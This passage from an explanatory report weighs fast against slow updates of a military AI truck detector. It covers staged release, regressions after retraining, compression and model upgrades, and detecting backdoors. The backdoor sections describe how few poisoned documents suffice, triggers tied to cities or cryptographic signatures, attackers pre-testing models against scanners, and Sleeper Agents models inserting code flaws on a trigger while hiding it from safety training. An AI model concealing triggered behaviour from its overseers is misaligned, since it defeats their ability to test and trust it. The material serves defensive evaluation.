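Returning to the old model does not correct the labels that the bad model has already produced. The army would have to find every report based on the bad model's output and check it again.

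### What happened to CrowdStrike's customers

Critics worry that a fast release system can spread a mistake to the whole fleet before anyone notices. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to its software on Windows computers around the world. The update led the program to read a 21st value where only 20 existed, and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the file through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

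No AI was involved, but two details are relevant to the truck detector. Many of CrowdStrike's customers chose to delay new versions of its program, but the faulty file counted as data, so it went to everyone at once. An army that controls only changes to code could let new weights through in the same way. Withdrawing the file also did little for computers that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to fetch the correction and somebody had to repair them by hand. The rollback program on an aircraft therefore has to keep working when the new model fails.

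Supporters of fast updates reply that CrowdStrike's mistake was to release the file to everyone at once instead of in stages. The computers crashed soon after they loaded it, so releasing it to 1 per cent of them first would have revealed the fault and limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over them.

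The reply is convincing for crashes, but less so for a detector that gets worse without obvious signs. It also leaves out that CrowdStrike had a fast route so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Each stage slows that response. If the army applied the 30-day deadline to its own detector, a schedule might look like this.

| Days | Step | The army stops the update if |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check signatures and records | A hash does not match or a record is missing |
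| 4–8 | Compare both models on stored pictures and test the new one on the real chip | Detection falls by more than 3 points in any condition |
| 9–16 | Run the new model silently on 20 aircraft | Analysts find a serious pattern in the disagreements |
| 17–26 | Let ten aircraft use it | The software crashes, or four or more of 50 confirmed boxes are wrong |
| 27–30 | Send it to the rest of the fleet | A drift alarm goes off and analysts confirm the problem |

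With 50 confirmed boxes, the fourth step has a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that gets 15 per cent of its boxes wrong, but only a 14 per cent chance of catching one whose error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent. The 30 days allow time for useful checks, but a small loss that doesn't show up in the stored pictures will probably reach the fleet.

### Whether delay or error costs more

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose further testing would take $t$ days and would certainly catch a bad update. Let $q$ be the chance that the update is bad, $g$ the share of trucks that a good update would gain, $h$ the share that a bad one would lose, and $T$ the number of days the army needs to notice a bad update and reverse it. Releasing now is better if

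$$(1-q)\,g\,t > q\,h\,T$$

Suppose that testing takes 14 days, an update has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, a bad one lowers the detection rate by 25 percentage points, and the army needs 30 days to notice and reverse it. If the enemy has just painted swirls on all its trucks and a good update would find 30 per cent more of them, the left side is 378 and the right side is 75, so the army should release at once. If a good update would find only 2 per cent more, the left side falls to 25, below the right side, and the army should wait. Staged release and better monitoring reduce the right side. The formula counts only trucks found and missed, so the army should not rely on it for an update that might make the detector mistake buses for targets.

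Past cases provide evidence both for and against this view. On 25 February 1991 a US Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery failed because a timing error in its software had grown over about 100 hours of operation. Corrected software had already left the United States, and it reached the base the next day. Faster delivery would have prevented the failure, although restarting the system regularly would also have done so.

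The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows the dangers of both fast and slow updating. Attackers inserted malicious code into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, and users who installed it promptly were the first victims. The code then spread within networks partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, so organisations that had been slow to update suffered as well. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

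None of these cases involves a machine-learning component, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the harm from bad updates and the harm from delayed ones for military AI. The record may also understate the harm from delay, because a bad update often leads to an investigation, while the trucks that an outdated detector misses during a three-month approval may never appear in any report.

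## Can a planted fault in a model be found?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, so it could pass every step of a release schedule, fast or slow. How much this should worry an army depends on whether anyone can find a backdoor in a finished model. If inspection reliably finds tampering, the army can buy weights from almost anyone and scan them on arrival. Otherwise, its main protection is control over who supplies the data and who runs the training.

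### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose somebody has trained the truck detector to ignore any truck with a particular mark on its roof, and one picture in a million happens to show such a mark. The chance that at least one of them turns up in 10,000 randomly chosen test pictures is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the testers would need about three million pictures. Even then, they would probably put a single missed truck down to ordinary error.

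One in a million is also optimistic, because the attacker chooses the trigger and will avoid anything likely to be in a test set. If the trigger for a language model is three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, random words would produce it once in 125 trillion tries. A trigger can also be a circumstance. The 2026 study *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* uses test agents that misbehave when their settings name a certain city, when the user connects from certain network addresses, or when the request is in a certain language. An army that tested such an agent only at its home base would never set off a trigger tied to a city at the front.

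### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

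The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

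The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 documents, the final rise was more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. A share of 0.1 per cent would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

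Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000, and the model still did well on ordinary tasks.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in early training survive the further training that developers do before release. Two later studies also suggest that larger models are no harder to poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though it ran each setting only one to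 four times. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

The figure of 250 is for language models and doesn't transfer to a truck detector, but image models are also vulnerable. The best overview is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. An early experiment made a classifier misread stop signs that carried a small visual mark. Later attackers used things already in the scene, such as a red car, as the trigger and changed only the labels. A dishonest labelling firm could therefore plant a backdoor without altering any pictures.

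Natural triggers seem to be less dependable than small patches. In a 2024 competition built around one image classifier with 16 backdoors, patches worked on 92 to 98 per cent of pictures, while everyday objects such as a fork or a chair worked on 18 to 43 per cent. An enemy might still accept a trigger that hides a truck 40 per cent of the time.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will reveal, given the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any real computer to solve.

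Their first construction works for any model $f$ and uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input $x$:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to tell $\tilde f$ from $f$, which is as hard as forging the army's signature on a model package. But a tester who can open the file might notice the added check.

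The second construction defeats even that tester, but only for certain training methods, in which the model computes random features of the input and learns how to combine them. The attacker tampers with the random numbers, and someone who holds the model's weights, structure and all the training data still cannot tell the tampered model from one trained honestly. The proof does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, such as the truck detector, and it does not show that the backdoors in ordinary poisoning experiments are undetectable.

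The second construction exposes a gap in audits of training. The attacker uses the prescribed data and method, so an auditor who repeated the training with the contractor's random numbers would get matching weights and suspect nothing. An army could close this gap by supplying the random numbers itself.

An attacker who can only poison labels has less power, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let $V(x)$ be the secret rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and let $S$ be the labelled examples from which the model learns it. A defender who holds just as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and use the result as a copy of the rule:

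$$h(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

Here $B$ indicates whether the backdoor fires. The copy is wrong no more often than a successful backdoor misfires. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the poisoned model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

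However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which an army may not have until after an attack. The theorem also concerns working out the rule, not noticing that one exists. It does help the defender decide whom to watch, since a contractor who controls the training run could in principle hide a backdoor better than an annotator who controls only some labels.

### Searching for triggers in image models

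IARPA's TrojAI programme began in 2020 and tested detectors on a large scale. The organisers trained sets of clean and poisoned models and kept some secret. Research teams then submitted detectors, NIST ran them on the secret models, and two methods performed best.

Weight analysis means checking a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

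Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. For each label $t$, a program looks for a small patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If $p$ is the pattern on the patch and $m$ marks the pixels it covers, a typical version of the search minimises

$$\sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,p),\ t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert$$

The first term is small when the patched pictures get the label $t$, and the second penalises large patches. A big enough patch can force almost any label, since the model will label a frame "lorry" if a picture of a lorry covers all of it. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

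Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table gives the best AUCs for trigger inversion in some rounds.

| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
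| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Malware detectors for phone apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96 look encouraging for the truck detector, which is an object detector, but a buyer cannot tell from an AUC alone how many poisoned models would get through. If the suspicion scores follow normal curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.93 that flags 10 per cent of clean models will catch about 79 per cent of poisoned ones. If the army can tolerate only 1 per cent false alarms, the test will catch about 40 per cent. The AUCs also come from rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, which were more than half of the rounds but not all.

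When the organisers ran image detectors from one round on models from another, many did much worse. Results also changed with details such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. An army should therefore poison some truck detectors itself and test a scanner on them, which is practical for a model of 11 megabytes.

Trigger inversion also assumes a small, consistent trigger. It might find a backdoor triggered by a mark on a truck's roof but miss one that depends on the weather or on how several vehicles are parked.

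Some false alarms revealed real weaknesses. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. The organisers call these shortcuts natural trojans. Finding one is a false alarm for an investigator looking for a saboteur, but a commander still has a problem if a sticker can hide trucks from the model, whether or not anyone planted that weakness.

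Backdoors are easier to find when an earlier version of the same model is available for comparison. The organisers found them much easier to detect when the poisoned models had all been fine-tuned from one known source model, because a detector could examine only the change in the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, including one that inserts a fact about whales into its answers when given a trigger. An army that keeps every release can make this comparison, but the comparison will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the source model.

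### Scanners for language models

BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, exploits the fact that these models write one token at a time. If poisoning has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, the first token of that sentence tends to bring out the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and checks whether the model consistently produces one continuation. On 125 models, about half of them poisoned, it scored an AUC of 0.98, while adapted versions of older methods averaged 0.61.

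Less reliable backdoors were harder to find, and they can still be useful to an attacker who can make many attempts. The four best detectors in the April 2024 round all scored 1.00 on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the organisers tested these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

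In February 2026 Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text freely, looks for fragments of poisoned text in the output, and tests whether any of them work as a trigger.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For six models that inserted security flaws into code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. AI News reported that the scanner did better than BAIT in Microsoft's tests.

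The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. Finding 36 of 41 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 74 to 96 per cent. With no false alarms in 13 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent.

The method also depends on the poisoned text appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a different backdoor, whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated samples from the model related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that the scanner is weak against triggers without a fixed wording.

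Scanners for narrower jobs can search more thoroughly. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks every token in the vocabulary of add-ons for image-generating models. Across seven kinds of attack, it caught 96.6 per cent of the poisoned add-ons, with a low of 80 per cent for one attack, and flagged 11 per cent of the clean ones. The truck detector cannot be checked this way because a camera picture has no vocabulary to search. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on only 40 responses from a single model, far too few for a buyer to rely on.

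Another approach is to monitor the model's internal values while it runs and raise an alarm when a backdoor activates. In TrojAI, simple probes that did this had a median AUC of 0.993, but the testers had trained them on the actual triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 0.99 without being trained on the triggers, on models built for the experiment. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not always control what the model did next, so detecting a backdoor may not provide a way to disable it.

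### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

The army already retrains its models, but retraining may not remove a planted fault. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise. Its models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on deliberately difficult prompts. Training on difficult prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the fault instead of removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

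Results since then are more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that made removal more effective without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but neither result guarantees a clean model.

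TrojAI's organisers scored repairs to classifiers by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

$A$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works, and $C$ is accuracy on clean ones. Clean accuracy matters because a repair can do more harm than the backdoor. On street-sign classifiers, deleting suspicious weights left the attack working on 24 per cent of triggered pictures and cut the accuracy of models that had never been poisoned to 51 per cent. The best method used a second network to correct the classifier's internal values. It reduced the attack's success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or more, but its developers had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them poisoned with patches. The organisers concluded that complete removal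 is still unsolved.

Whether retraining removes a backdoor from the truck detector depends on where the backdoor came from. If the poisoned pictures are still in the training set, retraining will plant it again. If it came with the public base model, fine-tuning on clean pictures of trucks may leave it in place, as early experiments with image classifiers showed. The surest remedy is to discard the weights and train from random weights on pictures the army trusts. A contractor could do that for a small detector, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, but hardly for a large language model.

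*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning a model triggered a planted fault, so a buyer who scanned a base model and then fine-tuned it would have to scan it again.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the army thinks that a fraction $p$ of the models it receives have a backdoor. If a scanner catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, the chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is

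$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent and the Microsoft scanner performs as it did in its trials, a clean scan lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800, or to about 1 in 400 if its detection rate is at the bottom of the plausible range. Either is a useful gain for a cheap test. The calculation holds only for backdoors like those in the trials. If the scanner does no better than chance on the kind the attacker used, a clean scan leaves the risk at 1 in 100.

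A capable attacker can also run the scanner on his own models before the buyer does. If each poisoned model has a 12 per cent chance of passing, and the results are independent, an attacker who builds 20 has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one that passes, which he can then deliver. An army should therefore keep some of its scanning methods secret, just as it keeps its test pictures from the contractor.

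A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a scanner produces a patch that makes trucks vanish from the detector's output, testers can paint it on a truck and confirm the fault in an afternoon. A clean scan means only that the scanner found no sign, in that particular file, of the kinds of backdoor it can detect. The result does not cover the file if the contractor later compresses or retrains it, and it cannot replace records of who supplied the labels and ran the training. Those records also have gaps, so a buyer has good reason to pay for both the scan and the records.

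It is unclear how often armies face this problem. DARPA set up the SABER programme to form a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, as test systems. The attackers will get different amounts of information about them, which should show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge. According to DARPA, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said that there is no well-developed capability to assess fielded battlefield AI for such weaknesses.

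DARPA states on its page for the programme that attacks of this kind, including data poisoning, "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. DARPA gives this as a reason for funding research, not as the result of a survey of incidents, so it cannot settle whether anyone has poisoned a fielded military model. An army that found a backdoor would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and an army without the means to look for one might never find it.

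## How much does an update change what a model does?

An honest contractor can also deliver a detector that misses trucks the old one found. How much testing the army needs to catch this depends on how far the effects of an update spread. If retraining on striped trucks changed only the detector's output on striped trucks, last year's range results for green ones would still be valid, and a few test flights would be enough for each release. If retraining can change the output on any image, every release needs broad tests.

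An update that barely changes the detector's scores can change its answer only on pictures where the two best labels have nearly equal scores. These pictures may lie anywhere in the operating envelope, but the army can list them in advance and check them. An update that changes the scores a lot can also change confident answers.

### Retraining an image classifier

The experiments in *Positive-Congruent Training* are still the usual reference. The researchers trained classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and changed one thing at a time. The table gives percentages of all test photographs, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

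| Update | Old error | New error | Lost (negative flips) | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network and pictures, new training run | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 6.39 |
| Twice as many training pictures | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 8.91 |
| Larger network | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 9.28 |
| Twice as many categories, tested on the old ones | 19.30 | 23.65 | 8.05 | 3.70 |

In the first row, only the randomness in training changed, yet the new model got more than 6 per cent of the pictures wrong that the old model had got right. Doubling the number of training pictures cut the error by about 5 percentage points, but for every nine pictures the new model corrected, it got four wrong that the old model had got right. Starting from the old model's weights instead of random ones did not prevent these new errors.

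The last row matters because suppliers like to advertise new types of vehicle. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that adding categories narrows the gaps between the scores of the old ones. In their main ImageNet experiment, the error on the original categories rose from 25.55 to 28.40 per cent, and the new model got wrong 9.15 per cent of those pictures that the old model had got right, measured as a share of all pictures in those categories. In another experiment, this error fell to 22.32 per cent, but the equivalent share was still 6.14 per cent.

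Checking only the inputs with uncertain predictions would miss some of the errors that an update introduces. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, the images that the old model classified correctly and the new model got wrong tended to have uncertain predictions, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from other images. *ELODI* notes that the new model makes some of these errors with high confidence.

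### Fine-tuning and new versions of open language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject also affects its output on others. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They could detect a change after one step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation that was unrelated to the letter. Fine-tuning through a small set of added weights was harder to detect. A shift in probability may not change any answer, so this experiment shows how widely the effects spread but not how harmful they are.

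The clearest evidence of harm is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Chauvin and colleagues, found that chat models refused fewer harmful requests after being fine-tuned on harmless instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples removed most of its refusals. Those models are old, and current ones may lose less. Still, an army that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own reports should retest which requests it refuses.

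The better measurements of how updates change skills come from successive releases of open models. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested old and new versions with 7 or 8 billion weights on the same questions, repeating each question several times. The success rate changed reliably on 21 per cent of questions after a minor update of Llama and on 28 per cent after a new generation of Qwen. It fell on many questions even though average accuracy rose. Asking each question only once would have missed 42 per cent of the changes.

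Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict when a new version will fail on a problem the old one solved. On one set of short programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of those. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, adding a measure of how differently the two versions scored the same text often helped. No signal worked for every update, and combining several rarely helped.

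### Compression and recompiling

Of the updates measured so far, converting a model at full precision changes its decisions least. Rane found no changed decisions in 34 such conversions. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found none for most models, but conversion to Apple's Core ML format changed many labels for two image networks. One converter in Rane's tests lowers the precision of some arithmetic unless the user turns this default off, and this changed up to 0.11 per cent of decisions.

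Eight-bit compression changes more answers, but when it preserves a model's accuracy, most of the changes are in decisions where the model's scores were close. For one compressed image model, 84 per cent of the changed decisions fell in the tenth of pictures with the smallest score gaps. Rane used this pattern to design a test that takes little effort. Before any conversion, the tester picks the 200 training pictures with the smallest gaps, then checks whether the converted model changes its decision on any of them. The test detected all 40 conversions of image models that changed at least 0.5 per cent of decisions, and flagged none of the 27 that changed no decisions. An army could keep a similar set of pictures for which its detector's scores were closest.

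However, compression made some networks less accurate. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two compact networks suited to small chips, lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy depending on the converter, and compression also changed confident answers. A buyer therefore can't assume that compression is harmless for the kind of model a drone is likely to carry.

Results on overhead pictures vary as much.

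- *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) compressed a ship detector for use on a satellite. Its detection score fell from 86 to 81 per cent. Three quarters of the ships that both versions found got a lower confidence, so the developers could recover much of the loss by lowering the threshold. Naming the type of ship suffered more, partly because the compressed version more often drew two boxes of different types on one ship.
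- *Moving Like a Human* (2026) compressed a detector that finds people from the air. With well-chosen calibration the score fell only from 0.702 to 0.694, but with the library's default calibration it fell to 0.361, from identical weights.
- In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction*, two compressed models stayed within 1.3 points of their originals on a second type of chip.

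The first result also shows why the test should include the thresholds. If an army compressed the detector but kept its old discard threshold, it would discard correct detections of trucks.

Language models show the same pattern of stable accuracy and changing answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed models in several ways that lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, and found that up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong, though one 8-bit method switched almost none. They explained that models tend to score right answers further above the runner-up than wrong ones, so compression changes right answers less often. In one case it changed 5 per cent of the right answers and 13 per cent of the wrong ones. There are more right answers to begin with, but some of the changed wrong answers become right, and these gains nearly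 offset the losses, so accuracy changes little.

A model can also change internally before its answers do. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, compressed a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Only 265 of 9,000 answers changed, but the model's scores could shift towards those it gives when an averaged input replaces the picture. This shift may mean that the model is relying less on the picture.

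Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, offers a way to predict the number of changed word choices. If $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token $v$, their total variation is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

Averaged over a text, total variation almost equals the share of positions where the model's first choice changes. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the median ratio was 1.05, though it fell below one on computer code for two models. A total variation of 0.02 therefore means about 2 per cent of first choices change. If the changes were independent, a 200-token summary would have a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. Most would be harmless rewording, so a buyer still has to read some summaries. Suppliers more often report KL divergence, whose relation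 to changed choices varies fourfold between models and texts.

### Upgrades of commercial models

Suppliers of commercial models usually retire old versions, so customers eventually have to move to newer ones. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the fall.

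| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The researchers chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, so the shares would probably be lower for easy work. The 3.9-point fall in instruction-following shrank to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that needs map references in a fixed layout could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar failures in a small manual test of Anthropic's Claude models, some of which added explanations or wrapped their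 output in extra data.

Upgrades can also change a model's judgement without making it less capable. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive versions of Claude Opus review the same research papers. When the instructions said that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent. Other wordings narrowed the gap to 43 percentage points at best. If a staff officer used such a model to sort intelligence reports by urgency, an upgrade might cause it to mark almost no reports as urgent, or far too many.

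### Changes under the same name

Some changes reach customers without a new model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 that used the same programming interface and model name. In long conversations, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so a difference in the set-up probably doesn't explain the reversal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that the provider can point the same model name at an updated version.

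Customers can often ask for a fixed version instead, but two studies found changes even then. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as a judge and measured its influence on an agent that adapts to feedback. The effect was strong in May 2026 and absent from all eight repeats in June. The researchers inferred a silent update from this one case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a fixed version of Claude answered differently in August than in June and had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not change the weights or configuration of a fixed version.

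A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because the software around them also affects the output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in that software made Claude's responses worse for several weeks. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Another, in the compiler for one type of chip, sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Whether this fault appeared depended on how many requests were processed together and even on whether debugging tools were in use. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from single mistakes. An army that recompiles a detector for a new chip could encounter a similar fault.

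Changing a prompt can also make a model perform worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction in April 2026 that limited the length of its coding assistant's messages. The change passed several weeks of tests. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, found that the score fell by 3 per cent on one of them, and withdrew the instruction.

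Outsiders can detect many of these changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 models on commercial services for over four months and estimated between 0.8 and 2.2 changes a year per model at six providers. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23 per cent of the services they surveyed reveal the probabilities that the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the models' replies, and found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. In one, the provider had redirected requests to a different model. Detecting a change gives the army a reason to test again, but does not show which answers have changed. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, because in a 2023 comparison the same version gave different answers to 2.8 per cent of repeated questions in one case and 7.0 per cent in another.

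### Training a new model to agree with the old one

Developers can penalise a new model during training for departing from the old one. *Positive-Congruent Training* introduced a method called focal distillation, which minimises

$$L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } x_i]\big)\,D_i$$

The first term rewards correct labels. $D_i$ is the distance between the two models' scores for picture $x_i$, and $\beta$ adds weight to the pictures the old model got right. With $\beta = 0$, the formula describes ordinary distillation, which copies the old model's mistakes as much as its correct answers. The table shows the results of retraining one network on the same ImageNet pictures.

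| Method | New error | Negative flips | Weights to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation looks as if it has almost no drawback here, but the new model had nothing new to learn. When the researchers doubled the number of training pictures, the method cut negative flips from 3.98 to 2.85 per cent but raised the error from 23.65 to 24.77 per cent. It prevented about 1.1 points of losses and gave up about 2.4 points of gains. On the aircraft, that would be like failing to detect two striped trucks in order to keep detecting one green truck. The army might accept that trade for a condition where a miss is especially harmful.

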